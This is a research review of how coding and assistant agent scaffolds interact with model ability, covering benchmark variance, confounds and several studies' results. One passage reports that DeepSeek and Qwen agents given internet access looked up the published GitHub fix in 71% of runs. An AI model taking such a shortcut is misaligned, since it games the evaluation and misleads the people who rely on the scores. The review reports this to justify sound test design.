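When the same model is rerun in the same scaffold on the same tasks, its score changes, because models usually choose their words partly at random and one early choice can affect everything after it. In one pair of runs that Bjarnason and colleagues examined, Qwen3-32B had to fix an issue in Django, a web framework. The first 93 tokens, or word fragments, were identical. Then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". They made different first tool calls, and only one fixed the issue. Both runs were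 at temperature zero, which turns off random word choice, but small numerical differences in the computation can still change a word.

Bjarnason and colleagues measured how much scores vary between identical runs. They ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs was between 2.2 and 6.0 points, depending on the combination, and the median standard deviation was 1.5 points. An improvement of 2 or 3 points between single runs may therefore be due to chance alone.

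The older *SWE-agent* (2024) reported a steadier overall score. Six runs with GPT-4 on SWE-bench Lite averaged 17.94%, with a standard deviation of only 0.49 percentage points. But results on individual tasks varied a lot between runs, and GPT-4 solved 32.67% of the tasks at least once. The average was steady because lucky and unlucky results mostly canceled out.

Averaging over several runs reduces the noise. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, each agent needs about 9 runs for an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point improvement, and 36 runs for a 1-point improvement.

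The difference between two gains combines four noisy scores instead of the two in a single gain, which doubles the variance and so the number of runs needed for each score. By the same formula, detecting the 2-point difference in the worked example would take about 18 runs of each of the four combinations, or 72 in all. A 5-point difference would take 3 runs of each. Few researchers can afford 72 runs of a large benchmark, so most studies can detect only large differences between gains.

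Small task sets make differences between scaffolds even harder to detect. Liu and Han, who use reruns to judge differences between scaffolds across seven models, estimate that with 45 tasks they would detect a 13-point difference only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a difference of about 5 points four times in five. Rerunning the same tasks also doesn't show whether the result would hold on different ones.

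### What a fair test needs

- At least three models over a wide range of ability, ranked by a measure from outside the experiment. Three scaffolds would also allow the double cancellation check.
- Tasks of graded difficulty, so that no model starts near 0% or 100%.
- The same stated baseline, compute budget and number of attempts for each model.
- Either no tuning for any model or equal tuning for all, with a record of the hours spent.
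- A look through failed runs for faults in the adapter or the scoring before anyone blames the model.
- Reruns of every combination, with enough runs to detect a difference between gains.
- All the raw scores, so that readers can check whether the conclusion holds on other scales.

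## Do elaborate scaffolds help weaker models more or less on coding tasks?

Hu and colleagues tested ten models and found that an elaborate scaffold generally helped weaker models more on bug fixing and stronger models more on larger programming jobs. Liu and Han tested seven other models, repeated many of their runs to measure chance variation, and found no scaffold that was better across models. On their larger set of bug fixes, the two weakest models did worse in elaborate scaffolds than in a minimal one, the opposite of what Hu and colleagues' bug-fixing results suggest.

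### Bug fixing with ten models

Hu and colleagues ran five Qwen and five DeepSeek models on the same 300 SWE-bench Pro issues in two scaffolds, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, with at most 250 steps per issue. They set the temperature to zero and turned off thinking, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.

With Qwen3-Max, the weakest of the Qwen models, OpenCode scored about 6 points higher than mini-SWE-agent. The advantage shrank gradually as the models got stronger, to 2.67 points with Qwen3.7-Max, the strongest. All five models took 36 to 38 steps per issue in OpenCode, but tool calls rose from 40 per issue with Qwen3-Max to 72 with Qwen3.7-Max, which made more calls in each step. The stronger models didn't need the extra calls much, since Qwen3.7-Max scored nearly as well in mini-SWE-agent with only 42 per issue.

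In the DeepSeek family, the middle models gained most. DeepSeek-R1, the weakest, made only 8 tool calls per issue in OpenCode, half as many as in mini-SWE-agent, while DeepSeek-V3 made 35 in OpenCode and 15 in mini-SWE-agent. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that models below some threshold can't reliably use a complex scaffold.

DeepSeek-R1 is an awkward basis for a threshold, though, because it probably differed from the other models in more than ability. Thinking was supposedly off for every model, but R1 wrote about 1,770 tokens per step in mini-SWE-agent, while the other four wrote fewer than 500, so it was probably still reasoning at length. The position of the peak is also unclear. In one passage, Hu and colleagues name V3 and V3.1 as examples of the models that gained more, and in another they name V3.1 and V3.2.

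### Gains on the public leaderboard

Hu and colleagues also compared scores from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard, which lists several scaffolds running the same Claude models. The table shows each scaffold's gain over mini-SWE-agent, with their figures converted to two other scales.

| Scaffold and model | Score in mini-SWE-agent | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds | Share of failures removed |
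|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | +9.6 | +0.39 | 20% |
| SWE-agent, Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | +4.1 | +0.18 | 12% |
| "Tools", Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | +10.4 | +0.43 | 22% |
| "Tools", Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | +7.5 | +0.35 | 21% |
| "Tools", Claude 4 Opus | 67.6% | +5.6 | +0.27 | 17% |
| OpenHands, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8% | +13.6 | +0.57 | 29% |
| OpenHands, Claude 4 Sonnet | 64.9% | +5.5 | +0.25 | 16% |

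In every scaffold, the weaker model gained more on all three scales, so the direction doesn't depend on which one is used.

The largest gain, 13.6 points, almost certainly comes partly from giving OpenHands four extra attempts per issue. The gain implies that OpenHands scored 66.4% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, reported 60.6% for OpenHands with one attempt per issue and 66.4% with five attempts, from which a separately trained model chose the best. All Hands AI, the company behind OpenHands, names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the model in its own copy of the post.

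With one attempt, the gain would be 7.8 points, or 0.32 in log-odds, and OpenHands would remove 17% of the failures. If the Claude 4 Sonnet entry also used one attempt, the difference between the two models' gains drops from 8.1 points to 2.3, and OpenHands removes almost the same share of each model's failures.

The remaining differences are also uncertain. Bjarnason and colleagues measured a standard deviation of 1.5 points per run, which implies a standard deviation of about 3 points for a difference between two gains. The corrected OpenHands difference (2.3 points) and the "Tools" difference between the two Sonnet models (2.9) are both smaller than that, while the SWE-agent difference (5.5) is nearly twice as large. All three gains for Claude 3.7 Sonnet also share the same mini-SWE-agent baseline score, so a single unluckily low baseline run would have made all of them too large.

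According to SWE-bench, its full leaderboard ranges from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them. Thinking settings also differ. Guo and colleagues, who collected scores from many sources, list OpenHands at 71.8% for the GPT-5 family, and mini-SWE-agent at 65.0% with GPT-5 on medium reasoning and 72.8% with a later, extended-thinking setup. OpenHands is either 6.8 points better or 1 point worse, depending on which mini-SWE-agent score is the baseline.

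*Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Verified (SWE-Agent Metrics)*, a table on the results-aggregation site Wizwand, covers newer models in the same scaffolds. SWE-agent's gain over mini-SWE-agent was 7.6 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 4.4 for MiniMax-M2.1, 3.8 for GLM-4.7 and 2.4 for Kimi-K2.5. It was close to zero for both Claude Opus 4.5, which had the highest scores, and Qwen3-Coder-Next, which uses only 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters at a time. Sonnet 4.5 had both the lowest baseline of the six models and the largest gain, but an unlucky baseline run would produce the same pattern. Across the six models, the gains don't rise or fall steadily with ability.

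Strong models' scores on SWE-bench Verified may also differ little between scaffolds because the remaining issues are hard for any agent. Guo and colleagues found much larger differences on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Among the 20 models with results in at least three scaffolds, the median gap between a model's best and worst scores was 13.6 points. The gap exceeded 20 points for both Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and the much stronger Gemini 3.1 Pro. These leaderboard entries used different budgets and prompts, but they give no sign that strong models stop being sensitive to the scaffold on every kind of coding task.

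### Larger programming jobs

Hu and colleagues repeated their comparison of the ten models on two less familiar kinds of work. They used 70 tasks from ProgramBench, in which the agent often has to write tens of thousands of lines of code and can run a reference copy of the program to see how it should behave. They also used all 54 tasks from GitTaskBench, in which the agent has to complete a practical task using an existing code repository.

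On ProgramBench, only the newest models consistently gained from OpenCode. On GitTaskBench, slightly older models also gained, starting with Qwen3.6-Max in the Qwen family and DeepSeek-V3.1 in the DeepSeek family. So the weaker models that gained from OpenCode on bug fixing did not gain from it on these two benchmarks.

Hu and colleagues attribute the reversal to the kind of task. Fixing an issue follows a fairly fixed routine and usually changes a few functions, and developers may have trained their models on such issues, so a strong model can manage without much help. A larger job leaves more decisions to the model, and only a capable model can use the extra tools well. The job's length may also matter, since small differences at each step compound.

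The step limit may have contributed to the result. To save money, the researchers cut ProgramBench's limit from 1,000 steps to 300. On bug fixing, the stronger Qwen models made nearly two tool calls per step in OpenCode but only one in mini-SWE-agent. If they did the same on ProgramBench, they could have taken more actions in OpenCode before reaching the limit. A weaker model that made one call per step would not have had this advantage. ProgramBench is also so hard that a floor effect could have hidden small gains for the weaker models.

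To learn which parts of a scaffold matter, Hu and colleagues built NanoHarness, a version of mini-SWE-agent with optional parts. They tested it on all 200 ProgramBench tasks with the strongest model from each family. The table shows some score changes relative to mini-SWE-agent, which scored 42.88 with Qwen3.7-Max and 45.14 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

| Change to the scaffold | Qwen3.7-Max | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
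|---|---|---|
| Typed file tools | +4.57 | +3.54 |
| Subagents designed for this kind of task | +5.91 | +4.46 |
| Context compression | −4.86 | −3.85 |
| All of NanoHarness's parts | +7.37 | +6.21 |
| OpenCode | +8.80 | +7.34 |
| Claude Code | +9.45 | +7.62 |

A written plan helped both models slightly, and general-purpose subagents lowered both scores. The successful subagents had jobs that closely matched the benchmark, such as studying the reference program's behavior and comparing outputs, so part of their gain came from knowledge of the benchmark. In one task, the model ran the reference program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests with mini-SWE-agent, but ran it only 43 times and passed 68% with NanoHarness. In another task, NanoHarness instead increased the number of trial runs, from 3 to 45, and raised the share of tests passed from 62% to 75%.

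Hu and colleagues tested these parts on only two strong models, so the results can't show which parts would help a weak model. Context compression, for example, hurt both models but might help one that loses track of a long history.

### Is changing the scaffold different from rerunning it?

Liu and Han ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code, with thinking on. They split SWE-bench Verified into two sets. The first, hard45, contains the 45 issues in the two hardest difficulty bands, which annotators expected to take at least an hour to fix. The second, pool447, contains the 447 other issues that ran in their setup, of which they could score 445. All seven models attempted hard45, and four attempted pool447.

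They then reran every model in at least one scaffold, and five of the seven in all three. If switching scaffolds changes the results no more than a rerun does, we have little reason to attribute the change to the scaffold.

On hard45, each of the three scaffolds came first with two of the seven models, and Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent tied for first with the remaining one. Averaged over the models, no two scaffolds differed by more than 1.5 points, and the 95% intervals for all three differences included zero. Changing the scaffold changed whether a model solved an issue in a median of 13% of cases, the same as a rerun, while changing the model did so in 26%. A model also edited nearly the same files after a change of scaffold as after a rerun.

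No scaffold seemed to be consistently better at particular issues, either. Liu and Han looked for cases where two scaffolds got different results on the same issue in both the first run and the second. They found twelve such cases with the two Qwen models. The same scaffold did better both times in five, and the better scaffold changed in seven.

The results on pool447 are more precise because it has ten times as many issues. In eight of the twelve comparisons between two scaffolds on one model, the 90% interval excluded a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval that excluded differences above 2 points. Results from a single run could still be misleading. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, the three scaffolds were within 0.2 points of each other in the first run. In the second, OpenCode beat mini-SWE-agent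 by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but over both runs the difference was 1.8 points and not significant.

The scaffolds differed more clearly in cost. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every call to the model, OpenCode about 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent about 800. With GLM-5.3-Flash on hard45, each solved issue cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode, but Claude Code did not solve detectably more issues. Mini-SWE-agent was not always the cheapest, because with DeepSeek-V4-Flash it took more steps and used the most tokens.

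### Two large exceptions

With Qwen3.8-27B on pool447, OpenCode scored 8 points lower than Claude Code and 9 lower than mini-SWE-agent. The most likely cause is a limit on the length of a single response. When the model reached the limit in the middle of its reasoning, OpenCode didn't prompt it to continue, and the run ended. This happened in 34 runs, of which 33 failed and 32 ended before the model had changed any file. The model reached the limit in 52 runs with Claude Code, but Claude Code almost always prompted it to continue, and only one of them ended at the limit.

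The cutoffs probably don't explain the whole gap. When Liu and Han left out the issues on which a run hit a limit or failed for technical reasons, OpenCode still trailed by 3 to 5 points. Quadrupling the response limit raised successes on the affected issues from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts, but the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.076). Adding Claude Code's continuation prompt to OpenCode had an even less certain effect.

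The other exception went the opposite way. On hard45, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 issues in both runs with OpenCode, but only 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's lead was 14 percentage points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On pool447, the two scaffolds were less than 2 points apart with this model, so the gain may be specific to hard issues. The gain is also likely to be an overestimate, because it is the largest of 21 noisy differences measured on hard45.

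### Did ability decide who gained?

Liu and Han do not analyze their results by model ability, but their pool447 scores allow a rough comparison. The table orders the four models by their score in mini-SWE-agent and shows how much the other scaffolds changed that score.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code's gain | OpenCode's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 71.5% | −1.8 points | −4.7 points |
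| Qwen3.8-27B | 79.3% | −1.4 points | −9.2 points |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 81.8% | +1.6 points | +1.8 points |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 93.1% | +2.0 points | +0.3 points |

Both elaborate scaffolds lowered the scores of the two weaker models and raised those of the two stronger ones. If these differences are real, the scaffolds helped the stronger models more, whatever scale is used to compare scores. For Claude Code, though, every gain and loss is 2 points or less, and the test for whether the four models differ gave p = 0.06. For OpenCode, the models clearly differ, but response cutoffs account for much of the largest loss. Both weaker models are also from the Qwen family, and Liu and Han ran them on their own machines instead of through the developer's service, so family or setup could explain the pattern as well as ability does.

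On hard45, HY4-Preview and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash each succeeded in 142 of 270 attempts across the three scaffolds. Yet switching from mini-SWE-agent to OpenCode lowered HY4-Preview's score by 6 points and raised DeepSeek's by 14. Ability, as measured on these issues, can't explain this difference.

For very strong models, the details of the scaffold seemed to make little difference to bug fixing. In Liu and Han's test, Claude Opus 5 solved 35 or 36 of the hard45 issues in normal runs of Claude Code. It solved 36 and 37 without the file-editing tools, 34 without the shell, and 34 in a year-old release of Claude Code. This fits Hu and colleagues' finding that their strongest models gained little on bug fixing. Liu and Han didn't repeat the test with a weak model, so it doesn't show whether weak models depend more on those tools.

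### Why do the two studies disagree?

The studies share two scaffolds but no models, and their designs differ in several ways.

| | Hu and colleagues | Liu and Han |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Ten, from two families | Seven, from five families |
| Scaffolds | mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent, OpenCode, Claude Code |
| Thinking | Off | On |
| Temperature | Zero | Provider's default |
| Bug-fixing tasks | 300 from SWE-bench Pro | 45 hard and 445 other issues from SWE-bench Verified |
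| Other coding tasks | ProgramBench and GitTaskBench | A small check on Terminal-Bench 2.1, with one model |
| Repeated runs | None reported | At least one per model |

On bug fixing, the two studies' results agree fairly well for strong models. OpenCode's gains of 2.67 points for Qwen3.7-Max and 0.6 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro would fit within Liu and Han's 5-point bounds. The results differ for weaker models, but the studies tested different kinds of weaker models. Hu and colleagues' are mostly older ones, such as DeepSeek-R1 and V3, while Liu and Han's are recent models with few parameters, whose developers may have trained them to work as agents.

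The thinking setting could account for much of the disagreement. Liu and Han turned thinking off for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on hard45, with two runs per setting. The model's success rate fell from 31% to 20% in mini-SWE-agent. It rose from 15% to 18% in OpenCode and from 23% to 26% in Claude Code, though both increases could easily be chance. OpenCode therefore trailed mini-SWE-agent by 16 points with thinking on but by 2 with it off. If other models behave the same way, turning thinking off weakened Hu and colleagues' baseline and made OpenCode look more useful. If weaker models also depend more on thinking in a bare loop, this could even have produced the larger gains for the weakest Qwen models. However, the test covered one model and 45 issues, and nobody has checked whether the effect depends on model ability.

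Hu and colleagues may instead have underestimated OpenCode's gains, because its search program may have been missing. OpenCode downloads this program when it first needs it, which fails without internet access. Liu and Han installed it in advance. Without it, OpenCode's solve rate with Qwen3.6-35B-A3B was 11 points lower on hard45, although the effect on pool447 was smaller and varied between models. Hu and colleagues also cut off the network for bug fixing and ProgramBench, but they don't mention installing the program.

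Cutting off internet access was still sensible, because a comparison with it would have measured willingness to look up the answer as well as skill at fixing bugs. In Liu and Han's early runs with internet access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models looked up the published fix on GitHub in 71% of their runs, while Claude models did so in 4 of 445.

### Which differences could be chance?

Hu and colleagues report no reruns or confidence intervals, but the variation in other studies roughly indicates how much their scores could vary. A standard deviation of 1.5 points for one run on 500 issues corresponds to about 1.9 points on 300. The standard deviation would then be about 2.7 points for a gain and about 3.9 for the difference between two gains. These estimates assume that scores vary as much on SWE-bench Pro as on SWE-bench Verified.

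By this measure, chance could easily explain the near tie for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a difference of two issues out of 300, and the 2.67-point gain for Qwen3.7-Max. The 6-point gain for Qwen3-Max, about 18 issues, is harder to attribute to chance because it is more than two standard deviations. But the claim that weaker models gain more depends on the difference between the two Qwen gains, which is 3.3 points, less than one standard deviation for such a difference. The gradual decline in gains across five models is somewhat better evidence than the two endpoints, but a few reruns of each model would be better evidence still.

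GitTaskBench has only 54 tasks, too few to settle much. Liu and Han calculate that with fewer than 55 tasks and their usual rate of disagreement between runs, a test of pass-or-fail results would never have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two scaffolds. In a second run, each family could well begin to benefit from OpenCode at a different model. The 70-task sample from ProgramBench is only slightly larger, so it is weak evidence that the less capable models gain nothing there.

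The strongest models' gains on the full ProgramBench set are much harder to attribute to chance. OpenCode, Claude Code and NanoHarness each beat mini-SWE-agent by 6 to 9 points with both models. Each model's three gains are measured against a single baseline run, but that run probably wasn't unusually bad, since two of the modified scaffolds scored below it. Liu and Han's results don't contradict these gains, because none of their tasks involved writing a large program from scratch.

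The evidence that strong models gain from elaborate scaffolds on large jobs is fairly good, but the evidence that weaker models gain more on bug fixing is thin. The type of help may matter as much as the amount. *CodeScout* (2026) tested a tool that adds context to bug descriptions, using GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 Coder 480B in three scaffolds. It reports that results improved throughout, and most for the models that were weaker as agents. A better bug description doesn't require the model to choose a tool or brief a subagent, so even DeepSeek-R1, which gained little from OpenCode, could benefit.

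## Who gains more on research and general-assistant tasks?

On general-assistant tasks, whether weak or strong models gain more depends on the scaffold. In the most carefully controlled study, Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest of five models, gained on hard questions from a scaffold that checks its answers. It did worse with a scaffold that makes it follow a plan, although most of the stronger models benefited from that one. The evidence on research tasks comes mostly from leaderboards, where the strongest models tend to gain most from elaborate scaffolds. However, these models usually run in scaffolds that their own developers built, so ability may not be the reason they gain more.

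### Three scaffolds on GAIA

GAIA's questions require web browsing, file reading and several steps of reasoning. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Jason Starace tested five models on 53 Level 1 questions and 86 harder Level 2 questions, with three attempts at each. Starace registered the predictions before collecting the data.

The baseline is a ReAct loop. In the multi-agent scaffold, the model plays three roles: a planner lists the next steps, an actor carries them out with tools, and a rater either accepts the answer or sends the work back for a new plan. In the planner-then-executor scaffold, the model writes a complete plan without tools. A fresh run of the same model must then follow that plan, and there is no check on the result.

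The table shows each model's ReAct score and how many points it gains with the other two scaffolds. It leaves out runs that failed because of a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models.

| Model | Level 1, ReAct | Multi-agent | Planner-then-executor | Level 2, ReAct | Multi-agent | Planner-then-executor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 45.9% | +2.4 | −22.5 | 31.4% | +19.3 | −6.9 |
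| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.0% | +12.9 | +13.4 | 52.3% | +22.1 | +18.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 83.0% | −2.4 | +0.6 | 55.8% | +27.9 | +26.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.6% | +4.4 | +5.7 | 69.4% | +5.8 | +16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.1% | +3.1 | +3.8 | 76.4% | +1.6 | +5.8 |

Starace predicted that more capable models would be less sensitive to the scaffold, and measured sensitivity as the gap between a model's best and worst scaffolds. On Level 1, the Claude models fit the prediction, with gaps of 25 points for Haiku, 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus.

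But the gaps have different causes. Haiku, the weakest Claude model, was the most sensitive to scaffolding because planner-then-executor hurt it badly. Even counting every attempt, it answered only 22.6% of Level 1 questions correctly with that scaffold, less than half its ReAct score. Sonnet, the middle model, has a large gap because it gained about 13 points in both elaborate scaffolds, more than the other Claude models gained.

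The prediction failed on Level 2. The gaps were 26 points for Haiku, 22 for Sonnet and 28 for Opus, and the gain from the multi-agent scaffold rose from Haiku to Sonnet to Opus. It also rose in log-odds (0.81, 0.98 and 1.40) and in the share of failures removed (28%, 46% and 63%). Haiku is ahead only when the gain is measured as a ratio of scores. Gemini and GPT-5.5 gained so little from the multi-agent scaffold that chance could explain it, although planner-then-executor gave Gemini nearly 17 points.

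Starace concludes that the model's family, more than its ability, decides whether the multi-agent scaffold helps.

### Which differences are firm?

To test for an interaction between scaffold and language model, Starace fitted two statistical models that predicted the log-odds of a correct answer from the scaffold, the language model and the question. Only one allowed the scaffold's effect to differ between language models, and it fitted much better (χ² = 122 with 8 degrees of freedom, p < 0.0001). Counting the failed runs as wrong answers lowered χ² to 83, still far higher than chance would explain.

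The true p-values are probably somewhat larger, because the test treats three attempts by the same model at the same question as nearly independent. A crude correction is to divide χ² by three, as if there had been only one attempt. The smaller χ² then falls to 28, which still gives a p-value below 0.001, so the scaffolds did affect the models differently.

It is much less certain that the multi-agent scaffold helped Opus more than Haiku. With both levels combined, Haiku's gain in log-odds was 0.53 smaller than Opus's (p = 0.049). The same crude correction would make this difference non-significant, and counting the failed runs as wrong answers shrinks it to 0.02.

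The result for planner-then-executor is stronger. Haiku's gain was 2.1 smaller than Opus's in log-odds, or 1.0 smaller if failed runs count as wrong.

The cleanest comparison in the study is between the two elaborate scaffolds, because both had the same tools. On Level 2, Haiku scored 26 points lower in planner-then-executor than in the multi-agent scaffold. Sonnet and Opus scored lower by 4 points or less, while Gemini scored 11 points higher. The 95% intervals for the Haiku and Gemini differences both exclude zero. Because the effect reverses direction between models (a crossover), it doesn't depend on how the scores are scaled.

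Planner-then-executor seems to demand more of the model, which must plan the whole search before looking anything up and then follow that plan for the rest of the attempt, even if it is bad. In the multi-agent scaffold, the planner gets another turn whenever the rater rejects an answer. Starace always used the same model for both phases, so Haiku never executed a stronger model's plan, and it may have failed at planning, execution or both.

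Starace also predicted that planner-then-executor would help most on questions with attached documents. This was nearly untestable because there were only 16 such questions, and Gemini and GPT-5.5 already answered all the Level 2 ones correctly in the ReAct loop. Haiku, by contrast, got 17% of them right on Level 1 with the planner and 30% on Level 2.

### Three problems with the baseline and the runs

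The ReAct loop gave the model a web browser to operate page by page, while the other two scaffolds gave it a web search tool and a text editor. The search tool used each developer's own search service where one was available. A gain over ReAct therefore reflects both the scaffold's structure and the different tools, and those tools may suit one developer's models better than another's.

This matters most for Opus. In the ReAct loop, it had the highest Level 1 score of the five models but scored 27 points lower on Level 2, while Gemini dropped 9 points and GPT-5.5 dropped 5. In the multi-agent scaffold, Opus scored above 80% on both levels. It made the fewest tool calls in the ReAct loop on Level 2, about 13 per attempt, while the others made 16 to 30. It may have had trouble with the browser or stopped too early. Either would lower its baseline and make its gain from any other scaffold look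 large.

It would also explain why the multi-agent scaffold appears to help models of middling ability most. When the five models are ordered by their Level 2 ReAct scores, their gains from the scaffold rise from 19 points to 28 and then drop to 6 and 2. Opus is in the middle of that ordering only because of its poor ReAct score, even though it is a flagship model like Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5.

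Reasoning was off for every model. Starace had registered a plan to leave it on, but turned it off after pilot runs showed that its cost varied unpredictably between developers. The comparison is still fair in that every model had the same handicap, but a scaffold that makes the model write a plan may partly replace the missing reasoning, so the gains could be smaller in normal use with reasoning on. In Liu and Han's test on hard coding issues, reasoning helped a Qwen model in the bare loop but had no detectable benefit in the elaborate scaffolds.

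The technical fault ended 314 Claude runs in the two elaborate scaffolds. It occurred when a model tried to open a web page whose address the software had removed from the conversation to save space. This would happen mostly in long runs, which were probably on the harder questions, so leaving these runs out likely overstates the gain from the elaborate scaffolds, while counting them all as wrong understates it. For the multi-agent scaffold on Level 2, the true gain is probably between 11 and 19 points for Haiku, 10 and 22 for Sonnet, and 14 and 28 for Opus. These ranges overlap too much to establish that the gain rises steadily with model ability.

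### Can a better scaffold make up for a weaker model?

Sonnet in the multi-agent scaffold scored 74% on Level 2, above Opus in the ReAct loop at 56%. But Haiku's best Level 2 score, 51%, was below the worst score of every other model.

Haiku had the lowest price per token, but each correct Level 2 answer cost about 55 cents in its best scaffold, nearly as much as the 57 cents for Opus in the ReAct loop. Gemini in planner-then-executor was more accurate (86%) and cheaper, at 23 cents per correct answer. These costs are estimates from token counts and published prices, and they omit some search charges.

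### Claude models in Claude Code

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard collects agents' scores and costs on benchmarks in science, coding, web browsing and general assistance. Most of its benchmarks have a specialist scaffold, designed for that benchmark, and a generalist one, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analyzed the leaderboard's results for 18 models in the post *Just a Wrapper?*.

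One of the benchmarks, CORE-Bench Hard, asks agents to reproduce the results of published papers from their code. Its specialist scaffold is CORE-Agent, and the leaderboard also has results for Claude models in Claude Code. Gundlach and colleagues describe the Claude Code scores as exceptionally high. They also found a negative correlation between the models' rankings in the two scaffolds, so models that ranked higher in CORE-Agent tended to rank lower in Claude Code.

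When two models swap places, the one that was behind must have gained more. But a capable model may score low in CORE-Agent because it works badly with that scaffold, as Opus perhaps did with Starace's ReAct loop, so the swaps don't show that Claude Code helps weaker models more. The comparison also covers only Claude models, and so few of them that one or two swaps could make the correlation negative.

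Claude Code might suit these models because Anthropic trained them in it. Gundlach and colleagues point out that Anthropic can train its models in the scaffold and adapt the scaffold to them, while outside developers can't easily do either. They present this as speculation, since their data can't separate the effect of that training from the effect of ability.

Results from other tasks suggest any such advantage is not universal. Claude Opus 5.5 gained little from Claude Code in Liu and Han's bug-fixing test, and Claude Opus 5 did better in OpenHands than in Claude Code on Terminal-Bench 4.

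### Weaker models in someone else's scaffold

In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 82 hard tasks from 29 benchmarks, including scientific, coding and general-assistant tasks. They ran each model once in Terminus-2, a scaffold in which the model acts only through a shell, and once in a commercial coding product. GPT, Claude and Gemini each ran in their own developer's product, and the other six ran in Claude Code. The table converts the published percentages to numbers of tasks.

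| Model | Product | Solved in product | Solved in Terminus-2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Codex | 23 | 16 | +7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Code | 17 | 13 | +4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini CLI | 11 | 9 | +2 |
| GLM 5.2 | Claude Code | 7 | 8 | −1 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Claude Code | 5 | 7 | −2 |
| MiniMax M3 | Claude Code | 3 | 5 | −2 |
| Qwen3.7 Max | Claude Code | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Code | 4 | 3 | +1 |
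| MiMo V2.5 Pro | Claude Code | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The three strongest models solved 13 more tasks in the products than in Terminus-2, and the other six solved 4 fewer. At first sight, this fits the idea that elaborate scaffolds need a capable model.

A floor effect probably isn't the whole explanation. Shi and colleagues made the benchmark hard by keeping only tasks on which three leading models had failed at least two thirds of the time. But if the products had raised the odds of success by the same factor for the six weaker models as for the three stronger ones, the weaker models would have solved about 40 tasks between them instead of 25. Each model ran only once in each scaffold, so some of the shortfall could be due to chance.

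The larger problem is that the strong models all ran in scaffolds from their own developers, while the weak models all ran in a scaffold from another company. Either greater ability or training for the scaffold would produce the same pattern. Running GPT-5.5 in Claude Code, or Qwen3.7 Max in a scaffold made for Qwen models, would help separate the two explanations.

Whatever the reason, Claude Code was a poor choice for the six weaker models. Running the full set of tasks cost between about 4 and 12 times as much as in Terminus-2. For Kimi K2.6, it cost $191 instead of $33 and solved two fewer tasks. (Part of the difference may come from how these models were served, which limited savings from reusing earlier text.)

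### Uniform and model-specific effects

Some scaffolds on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard help nearly every model, an effect Gundlach and colleagues compare to a rising tide. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of scientific data-analysis tasks, models were consistently more accurate and cheaper to run with the self-debugging scaffold than with the generalist one.

On GAIA, switching from the generalist scaffold to Open Deep Research, a specialist one, helped some models and hurt others. A model that beat another in the first scaffold had only about a 58% chance of beating it in the second. DeepSeek V3 and OpenAI's o3 both dropped many places in the ranking, although o3 is much stronger. Across the leaderboard, scaffolds had uniform effects about as often as model-specific ones.

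The difference could come from the kind of help each scaffold gives. Self-debugging gives the model an error message to act on, while a research scaffold leaves it to decide what to look for and when to stop. The leaderboard data aren't enough to test this because they don't separate the parts of a scaffold.

Neither pattern shows whether weak models gain less. Gundlach and colleagues suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more, which would make the AI industry more concentrated, but they say their data are not enough to show it. They call the analysis, which Claude Opus carried out under their guidance, a first pass.

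### Why do studies disagree about whether scaffolds matter more than models?

Gundlach and colleagues found that scaffolds explained more of the variation in their data than models did. Shi and colleagues found that models explained more in a separate experiment covering 54 benchmarks. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) also found that models explained more in *MedicalHarness*, which tested agents on 107 medical tasks such as searching patient histories and resolving insurance denials.

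| | Gundlach and colleagues | Shi and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 18, all frontier models when released | 8, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 open-weight models, 26 to 120 billion parameters |
| Scaffolds | Mostly a specialist for each benchmark and one generalist | Terminus-2 and each developer's own product | The same 5 scaffolds for every model |
| Adjusted for cost | Yes | No | No |
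| Finding | Scaffolds explain more variation | Models span 5.2 times as wide a range as scaffolds | Models 58% of variation, scaffolds 12% |

The adjustment for cost probably explains much of the disagreement. Gundlach and colleagues first predicted each score, in log-odds, from the benchmark and the cost of the run, then checked whether adding the model or the scaffold improved the prediction more. Because stronger models usually cost more, cost already accounted for some of the difference between strong and weak models. The result is therefore about how well a model or scaffold performs for the money. In the most extreme cases, a specialist scaffold matched the generalist one's accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost.

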